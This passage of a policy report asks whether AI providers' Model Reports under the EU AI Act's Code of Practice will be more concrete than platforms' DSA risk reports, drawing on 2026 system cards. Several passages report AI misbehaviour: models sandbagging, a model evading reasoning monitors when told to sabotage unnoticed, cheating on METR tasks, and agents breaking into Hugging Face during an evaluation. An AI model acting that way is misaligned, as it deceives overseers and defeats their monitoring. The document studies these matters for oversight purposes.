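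Planning rules can nevertheless change what firms do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some in states that required pollution-prevention plans and some in states that did not. Plants under planning rules reduced their toxic releases more. But American plants also had to report those releases, in pounds, to a federal inventory, which provided a measure of success independent of the plans. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act provides an equivalent measure for most systemic risks.

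The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how compliance can become symbolic. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they responded. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, which were visible signs of compliance but left managers considerable freedom to decide how much else would change. Some of these offices may have restrained managers and others may have been for show, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell the difference.

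*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) later examined how judges treated these offices and rules, using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to defer to an employer's compliance structures without looking closely at whether they worked. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity". Companies interpret an unclear law, their interpretation becomes normal practice, and the courts then adopt that practice as the meaning of the law. The claim that the AI Office will judge providers by the providers' own criteria is a very similar prediction. The process starts with the "first mover advantage" that Jóźwiak saw in the platforms' position.

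Michael Power, an accounting scholar, offers a reason why the resulting documents are so full of procedure. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argued that auditors of complex organisations often check the system of controls instead of the activity those controls govern, and that organisations respond by producing records that auditors can inspect. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) he added that professionals also start to manage a secondary risk, the damage to their own reputations if something goes wrong, and become more defensive about what they put their names to. On Power's account, a company therefore has a motive to write vaguely even where no regulator threatens a fine.

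These theories fit the platform reports well, but they would fit almost any disappointing report after the fact. They are less useful for predicting how general a document will become, or how quickly. A case where researchers have measured the text helps with those predictions.

### Risk factors in American company filings

Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to include a section on "risk factors" in their annual reports, explaining what could make their shares a risky investment. Each company writes its own section. The SEC told them not to present risks that could apply to any company, much as the DSA requires providers' assessments to be "specific to their services".

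*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), by Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, uses software to analyse companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Over the same period, companies shared more wording with one another, repeated more from the previous year, and mentioned specifics such as names, dates and amounts less often. Of the 150 topics into which the researchers sorted the text, three (risk factors, internal controls and fair-value accounting) accounted for virtually all the growth in length and played a major role in the other trends.

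In 2020, after discouraging boilerplate for fifteen years, the SEC changed its rules to make companies put any generic risks at the end of the risk factors section, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

That history supports the forecast, but other studies of the same disclosures complicate it. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risk wrote more about it and that investors used the information. Even if its individual sentences are dull, a section can still inform readers through its length and choice of topics.

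Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) casts doubt on the assumption that fear of legal trouble makes companies vague. Before the SEC required companies to disclose risk factors, an American statute protected them from some lawsuits over their forecasts if they had attached meaningful warnings. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risk factors, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Once disclosure became compulsory, the gap closed because the other companies improved. Legal risk therefore led to better disclosure when disclosure protected the company. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act offers comparable protection to a company that reports an unfavourable finding, so lawyers' incentives in Europe are probably closer to what the pessimists assume.

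The American precedent is more like the platform reports than like Model Reports. A company listing risk factors does not have to measure any of them, set a limit or explain what it would do if a risk exceeded that limit. The Code requires signatories to do something like all three, at least on paper.

### Where the argument is weaker for AI

The Code is much narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues explain that it still recognises every area of harm in that definition, but singles out four risks by name: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company can at least try to test whether a model helps someone break into a network, but it would have more trouble designing a test for harm to "society as a whole", which the Act's definition also covers.

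Critics of a draft objected to this narrowing. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president, argued "by analogy to the DSA" that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the risks themselves "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance". If they had succeeded, AI providers would have started from something closer to the platforms' open-ended list, and the first step of the pessimistic argument would have applied to them almost unchanged.

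The argument still applies to fundamental rights. Providers must consider these rights when identifying risks, but they are not among the four named risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect requirement will ensure that providers and the AI Office address problems such as large-scale discrimination. Carey had already noted that a draft of the Code demoted fundamental rights. He expected providers to concentrate on risks they can quantify and model technically, because their expertise lets them largely determine the scope of the assessment.

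Carey predicts a different failing from boilerplate. A Model Report could be precise about cyber-attacks and barely cover discrimination, and a reader checking it for vague sentences would not notice the omission. The Act's wording may even permit this. It limits systemic risk to risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some regret, that the prevailing reading covers only risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. Discrimination is also a risk with older models, so a provider could argue that it falls outside the assessment, however serious it is.

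The Code also constrains self-written criteria more than the DSA does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the main constraints. Providers must link their risk tiers to what the model can do and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, later gains in capability and the limits of the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model's deployment or not deploy it.

How much this matters depends on how a provider words its tiers. Suppose one provider sets its limit at "material assistance to a skilled attacker", and another at the model breaking into a specified type of network without human help. Both have written a tier, but only the second has committed to a test that could stop a release. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the Code calls for measurable tiers, which would seem to rule out the first wording, but also finds "insufficient operational guidance"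 in the Code on turning such requirements into working systems. Martino Lena acknowledges that providers must justify their acceptance criteria, but replies that they also have discretion over how much justification is adequate. Unless the AI Office rejects loosely worded tiers, the Code's requirement will constrain careful providers more than careless ones.

Lawyers for AI providers have reasons for caution, but some of those reasons are weaker than they were for platforms. The full Model Report is not published, so journalists and litigants cannot easily quote an awkward passage, though officials who can propose a fine will still read it. Saying too little is also a legal risk under either law, as the TikTok Lite case showed.

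The AI Office can also run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena notes, so it does not have to rely only on criteria the provider defined and results the provider selected. But the Commission had wide powers over platforms too, and their reports still improved very little in substance over three rounds.

### Whether similar laws produce similar documents

The two laws are similar in form, but this is weaker evidence that the reports will be similar than it first appears, partly because a better legal concept does not guarantee a better report. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it does not limit the term to the most advanced services or require an effect on the EU market. Yet the platforms' reports under the DSA contained hardly any measurements. The AI Act's concept is narrower and, in their view, worse, but it could easily lead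 to more concrete reports about fewer kinds of harm.

Hacker and colleagues also record a criticism of the AI Act that they call "risk theatre". On this view, the Act's duties may give an appearance of strong safety governance while leaving it unclear what the risks are. The criticism is aimed at the law's concepts, and unclear concepts make empty reports more likely. But a provider can avoid the problem in its own report by defining a risk clearly and testing for it, even though the law does not require this.

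The platforms' record suggests that the style of these documents is hard to change once companies have settled on it. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, introduced the 2026 reports by calling such documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The companies wrote the 2026 reports after critics and regulators had published detailed reviews of the earlier ones. The complaint is about readability, though, and a report that is hard to read may still contain useful findings.

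The argument from similar form is strongest for a provider that has not signed the Code. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out, the Code's detailed requirements bind only its signatories. Other providers must meet Article 55, which, like Article 34 of the DSA, calls for an assessment but does not require the company to set risk tiers or name a result that would stop a launch. Among signatories, the argument is strongest for risks the Code does not name and weakest where a provider has made a model's release depend on a test the model could fail.

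## The argument that AI model reports will be different

The main reason to expect better reports from AI providers is that they face much greater demands under the Code than platforms do under the DSA. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments and four appendices, and even sets a minimum number of test samples for each report.

Soder and Prović (2025) made a version of this argument in *From Code to Compliance*, written for the think tank interface. They argued that the Code is more prescriptive than AI companies' earlier voluntary pledges because it specifies what a company must test, at what stage and how to document it. They did not compare the Code with the DSA, so that part of the argument is this report's reconstruction.

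The chapter's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is easiest to follow through a single risk. The model in the earlier example broke into 9 of 40 test networks with its safeguards switched off. To continue that example, this section assumes that the model's provider has signed the Code. The provider and its numbers are invented, but the requirements are real.

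### From naming the risk to testing for it

Under Commitment 2, the provider compiles a list of possible risks from five broad types, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and decides which are systemic. It must also assess the Code's four named risks, whatever its own list contains. One of these is cyber offence, which means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by making them much easier for unskilled people to carry out or by automating the search for software flaws. The provider therefore can't overlook cyber-attacks the way TikTok overlooked influencers in political campaigns.

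It still has more freedom with fundamental rights, although Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission mentioned them alongside the four named risks when enforcement began.

For each risk, the provider must then write scenarios of how the harm could come about. One might describe a criminal gang with little technical skill that uses the model to break into a hospital's network and hold patient records to ransom. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". The scenarios affect how hard the provider must test the model, because testers must get at least as much out of it as the attackers in the scenarios could. A provider that imagines only amateurs can therefore test less aggressively than if it had imagined a foreign intelligence service.

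Commitment 3 requires the provider to analyse each risk by gathering background information, such as past attacks and what rival models can do, and then testing its own model. Appendix 3 requires the test results to be accurate within the test, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by giving it extra tools and computing time. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods.

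Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a suitable older model or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The imaginary provider builds its 40 networks, switches off the model's safeguards, gives it hacking tools that a gang could buy, and counts 9 break-ins. An outside laboratory repeats the test. Article 34 does not require a platform to run a comparable experiment on its recommender system. But the Code does not specify the test, so the provider decides how many networks to build and how closely they resemble a real hospital's.

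The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which is the Code's loosest requirement. The estimate may be a probability distribution, but it may also be a single word such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". TikTok's "Medium" rating for fundamental rights would fit the single-word format.

### The decision to release

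Under Commitment 4, the provider applies its risk tiers and safety margin to these findings. Tiers are compulsory for cyber offence, but for a risk not named in the Code, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose the provider's Framework treats general release as unacceptable once a model can break into more than 10 of the 40 networks. The provider subtracts a margin of 4, because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and attackers' tools will improve. That leaves a limit of 6, so if the model broke into 9 networks, the provider can't release it to everyone as it stands. With a margin of 1, the limit would have been 9, and the provider could have released the same model to everyone.

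The Code sets no numbers for the tiers or the margin. But the provider's criteria must be "pre-determined", according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal forum, which makes them harder to change to suit a result. If the provider raised its limit from 6 to 9 after seeing the score, it would have to record the change, the date and the reason in its Framework, and show the AI Office the new version.

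For a model whose risk is unacceptable, the Code lists possible safeguards, including filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. Soder and Prović point out that the Code doesn't specify which ones to use. But the more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test whether people can defeat it. The imaginary provider limits the model's autonomous mode to vetted customers, then checks whether other users can get the public version to carry out similar attacks.

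Vetting customers does not stop someone from using a stolen copy of a model, so Commitment 6 requires protection against theft. The Code is much more exact about this requirement. The defences must at least be designed to protect against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos resembles this path. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime. This matches the Code's option of staged access. Anthropic restricted access before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The case shows that concern about a model's hacking ability can change how a company releases it, but it is weak evidence that the Code caused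 the change.

### What the Model Report must contain

Commitment 7 requires the provider to set out this reasoning, and the evidence for it, in the Model Report. The report also describes the model and how the provider intends it to behave, including which topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already writing specifications of how their models should behave.

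The provider must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it reached the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must state what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. The imaginary provider might write that its justification would no longer hold if vetted customers began reselling access, or if a new tool raised the model's score above 10. Article 34 does not require a platform to say what would prove its assessment wrong.

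The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must attach at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, selected at random, which prevents it from choosing only flattering examples.

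But five is a small sample. If the provider made one attempt on each network, five attempts chosen at random from the 40 would include none of the 9 break-ins about a quarter of the time. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to add any records that materially affect understanding of the risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for more samples.

The provider must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The deadlines are much tighter than the platforms' yearly cycle.

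| Event | What the AI Office must receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The provider launches a model | Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later if the provider is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report without delay |
| The provider changes the model in a way that undermines its justification | Updated Model Report | Finished before the changed model goes on the market, and sent within five business days of approval |
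| Six months pass since the last report on one of the provider's most capable models | Updated Model Report | At least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed |
| The model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | Initial incident report | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |
| The model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Initial incident report | Within two days of learning of the model's involvement |

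A provider must also revise its Model Report if a serious incident undermines the case for treating the risk as acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation into the break-in the following month. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

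Under the Code, a provider doesn't need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore skip these steps by comparing its new model with one that never went through the Code's assessment.

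### What providers were already doing

AI companies were familiar with much of this work before it became a legal matter. In the Oxford study *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures.

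The study cautions that its comparison does not indicate legal compliance. A passage in a company's policy shows that the company had promised or described something similar, but not how well the company carried it out. Still, the study makes it harder for providers to argue that the Code demands unfamiliar work.

Companies can also recycle text about their existing practices. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work already lined up with the Code. Facebook's first DSA report also mostly formalised what the company was already doing. AI developers may do better because their existing practices include tests with results.

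Another reason for optimism is the small number of providers. In a statement published with the Code, the independent experts who chaired its drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. A supervisor with so few companies to watch could read every report closely. This is an inference from the chairs' figure, which they gave to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

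Providers also had the year before enforcement to work with the AI Office, as artificialintelligenceact.eu pointed out. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* refers to "informal compliance dialogues" between the two. Both advantages depend on how the AI Office uses them.

### Whether criticism would improve later reports

Even if the first Model Reports are poor, later ones might improve. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024), written before any platform had published a report, describes a "virtuous loop" through which platforms' assessments could improve. Platforms assess their risks, auditors and regulators review the assessments, and civil society groups give their own views, which the platforms then have to address. Over several rounds, those groups would help define what a good assessment looks like.

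Eder's proposal has demanding conditions. He wants the Commission to run the procedure without deciding for itself what counts as harmful to public debate, because freedom of expression directly limits what public bodies may do. Platforms would have to consult civil society and account for what they heard. He also suggests that social media councils could turn conflicting demands into solutions that companies can implement.

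The first three rounds of platform reports did not meet those conditions, and ECNL found no response to outside research in them. That is a reason to doubt that the loop will develop by itself, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a regulator made companies answer their critics.

Most outsiders will see a summary of an AI Model Report at best, so the AI Office and outside evaluators will have to provide most of the criticism, rather than the people who criticized the Digital Services Act reports. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing provisions on public transparency to be removed at a late stage.

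The Code gives these evaluators some protection. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. When the provider reviews its Framework each year, it must also record any failures to follow it.

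The loop could be simpler for AI in one respect. Eder opposes official standards because they could let governments decide what people may say. That objection is weak for a test of whether a model can break into a network, so the AI Office could set a standard without waiting for civil society to develop one. It is stronger for harmful manipulation, where the regulator would have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

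### Longer reports or better ones

Detailed rules may simply produce longer reports. The American risk-factor disclosures, which grew longer and less specific, lend this some support. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, made the related complaint that some provisions were overly complex and inflexible, and would consume "finite risk management resources" without clear added value.

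The objection is right about the parts of the chapter that call for descriptions of processes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample Framework, based mainly on the Code, for a hypothetical AI developer. If someone can write a plausible Framework for a company that doesn't exist, a real company can write one that reveals little about itself.

The objection is much weaker where the Code requires results. A provider can't supply random samples from an evaluation it never ran, or honestly compare a model with and without its safeguards unless it has tested both. These samples and comparisons make a report longer, but officials can check them.

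Real results can still be hard to interpret. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission acknowledged that the Code has no formal key performance indicators but considered its reporting commitments adequate for now. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. Biological risk is one of the four risks the Code names, so the problem arises even where the Code is most specific.

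Christoph proposes that every Model Report include a standard summary of the model version tested, the access given to evaluators, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests, and the hazards covered. Providers could still design their own evaluations. He warns that without a common structure, regulators in different countries would each develop their own template.

### Guidance on who decides and on what they may decide

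The European Commission can reduce providers' discretion by explaining how it interprets the Code. The Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 does this for the duty to allocate responsibility for risk. The study interprets the duty based on its wording, legal context and purpose, and draws on practices in other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for all three measures in the commitment, but its checklist covers only Measure 8.1, on defining responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification.

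The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes satisfies that measure. Among other things, a board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk, executives who run research or products manage it, and another executive, who is not responsible for research or products, monitors how they manage it. A provider organised differently can argue that its own division of responsibility is clear enough. The study's detailed checklist makes a weak argument of this kind harder to defend, so the study does narrow providers' discretion.

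But it narrows discretion over procedure, and the imaginary provider could still choose a safety margin of 1 instead of 4. Any effect on results would be indirect. An executive with no product to launch has less reason to favour a small margin, and Measure 8.2, which covers computing resources for those responsible for risk, could affect whether testers can run a model long enough to find out what it can do.

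The AI Office has also issued guidance that is more directly about release decisions. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office told the Code's signatories at a July 2026 meeting that providers may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such a clause lets a provider judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Without the guidance, the imaginary provider might argue that releasing its model would make little difference if a rival's model could already break into 12 of the 40 networks. The guidance makes it harder to set aside a bad result this way, although the provider still chooses the limit.

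GovAI recommends going further for biological risk. Providers would link each capability threshold to a named response and use a standard format to report how much a model helps someone carry out biological work. Some of these recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

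## Whether technical test results keep a report concrete

Optimists expect the test results that the Code requires to make Model Reports specific, even if a company's lawyers would prefer them vague. Pessimists can reply that the company still chooses the tests, scores them and decides what it may do based on the scores, so a report can contain many numbers without committing the company to anything.

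### System cards as evidence

Outsiders can't read full Model Reports, so the nearest public evidence is in system cards, which can draw on the same testing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic says it assessed the model's risks partly under its Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework sets out how the company meets the EU's Code and a Californian law on AI transparency.

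A card may still be a poor guide to a Model Report. Companies leave out details that could help an attacker. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a public summary of a fuller internal report, so the AI Office may receive something more specific than the public does. But a company also decides most of what goes into its card, and can give the most space to tests that make it look careful.

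Cards vary between companies too. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Cards from these two developers are therefore better evidence of what a provider can report than of what a typical provider will report.

System cards weaken one part of the pessimistic argument, that lawyers will remove unfavourable findings for fear of giving the AI Office material for a case. The Office's officials can already read system cards, so lawyers already had that reason to remove such findings from them, yet several remain.

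### What companies put in writing in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, assesses the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

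Another company could reuse that passage only if its own model fell between the same thresholds, and a different finding would presumably have required different safeguards. By contrast, the number of removed posts in TikTok's 2025 report would not have obliged TikTok to do anything, however high or low it was.

Anthropic's card is harder to check where it covers AI research. The company wrote that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. That claim is specific, and the result could have been different, but outsiders can't inspect the work that Anthropic measured.

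OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, is at least as specific. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

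To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

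The security firm Irregular obtained a more modest result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI published that finding and still applied the Critical label. A company trying to avoid the label could have relied on the finding, or questioned whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" systems.

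Once OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical, it strengthened its security further and paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards, but it still released the model.

Both cards include findings that reflect poorly on the models. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-using agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. By contrast, Liberties and EPD found that TikTok's 2025 assessment of election risks contained no negative findings.

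Unlike boilerplate, test results can also be wrong because the test was flawed. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers gave it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

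### What "low" means

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk is harder to interpret. It sums up in a word or two the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", reasoning from its earlier rating of Fable 5. On 1 September it raised its rating to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it kept that rating for Opus 5.5.

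Anthropic said it made the change because it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A test score did not prompt the change. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, its most comprehensive alignment test, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 received a worse rating than Opus 5 even though it did better on this test.

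That can be a reasonable judgement, because an incident outside the audit may reveal a problem the audit misses. But it means nobody can work out the rating from the scores. Even the company can misstate the rating. Anthropic (2026) first published its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with "low" in the summary, then corrected this on 25 June to "very low" to match the body of the text.

A critic who doubts a test score can ask to rerun the test, but doubting a one-word rating means examining the whole argument behind it. Anthropic publishes that argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which divides it into eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. A critic can challenge one of these claims directly, whereas TikTok's "Medium" rating for fundamental rights gave ECNL much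 less to challenge.

Comparisons over time are less reliable because Anthropic's earlier and later ratings may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic earlier described Claude Opus 4.6 as posing a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also has a chapter on sabotage, but the corresponding chapter in the August report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings.

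### How one test can give several answers

Judgement also affects the scores. Martino Lena gives an example from the Astra card. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test of dangerous knowledge could mean either that the model cannot answer or that it is withholding the answer. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but argues that it involves choosing between the risk of overstating what a model can do and the risk of missing it, and that the card does not distinguish this choice from a technical step.

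Counting refusals as successes changed the outcome of one test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create biological threats, and used the experts' consensus score of 80% as a threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% with refusals counted as successes. If the testers asked each question once, those scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 mistakes.

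SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that ran its own biological tests on Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores. On OpenAI's test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The same answers can therefore produce a score of 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on how refusals are counted.

OpenAI deserves more credit than Martino Lena gives it here. It published both scores and described the higher one as a conservative upper bound, so readers can see how the choice affects the result and use the lower score instead. With the lower score, two of its four tests of practical biological skill would be above their thresholds instead of three, and OpenAI might well have applied the same safeguards as a precaution. It could also have avoided much of the ambiguity by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse, as it did for its tests of more advanced biological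 design.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced a much wider range. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours.

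Depending on the scoring rule, a provider could state in its Model Report that the model can do half of the tasks that take an expert about a day and a half, nearly two working weeks, or more than six working weeks. Each statement would be specific and based on the same test. If the provider's Framework required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, the scoring rule would decide whether the model needed them.

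No scoring rule suits every purpose. A customer who wants to know whether the model can finish a long software project should count cheating as failure. For someone assessing loss of control, the cheating may matter more than the score. In a cyber evaluation, getting round the rules may be the skill the testers want to measure. METR had also warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are far above that.

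A provider gives the AI Office much more information by reporting all three figures and explaining the rule behind each than by reporting only "11.3 hours", though that number alone looks just as concrete. The Code's requirement to explain how testers scored each evaluation matters because, without that explanation, an official has no reason to suspect that the other figures exist.

### Deciding what a result permits

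Even when a result is undisputed, the company still has to judge whether to release the model. Martino Lena's other example from the Astra card is about OpenAI's monitoring systems, which check the reasoning Astra writes out before it acts for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring is less reliable if the model can control what it writes in that reasoning.

OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and small letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company told it to carry out sabotage without being noticed.

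OpenAI released the model anyway. It reasoned that the failures came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Martino Lena argues that better science could not have settled the matter, because someone still has to decide what counts as harmful and as a good evaluation.

The company wrote that it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for the limit in that passage, though it promised to explain more in the coming months. The company measured the problem to a tenth of a percentage point, but the rule that might stop a future release is about as vague as a platform's promise to review its policies regularly.

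The Code requires tiers for loss of control, so an AI Office official who read that passage could reasonably ask which tier the limit belongs to and what number OpenAI meant.

### Tests that stop being informative

A test becomes much less useful once models score near the top, which researchers call saturation. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) expected fixed safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance and suggested updating them every six months. He also warned that without standard procedures and protection against gaming, companies' results could be manipulated or impossible to compare.

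Saturation is already affecting how companies reach their conclusions. OpenAI retired two tests it had used to judge whether models reached the "High" cyber level, and is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical biological skill. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's formal tests no longer revealed much. By that account, Anthropic could not use its tests to rule out a higher level of risk from autonomous research, and went ahead partly based on a survey of its employees. Reviewing a later card in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on impressions.

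A company can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing a new model with an older one. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published a month later, used nearly the same words. The risk assessment in the July card for Opus 5 also began with a comparison to a more capable model.

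The formula is more than boilerplate, because it would be false of the company's most capable model. But each new conclusion depends on an older assessment, and the comparison may leave something out. thezvi accepted the reasoning for Opus 5 on condition that someone had checked whether a faster model at half the price changed the conclusion. A criminal who can't afford to run the older model a thousand times may be able to afford to run the new one that often. The Code's exemptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" give providers another reason to argue by comparison.

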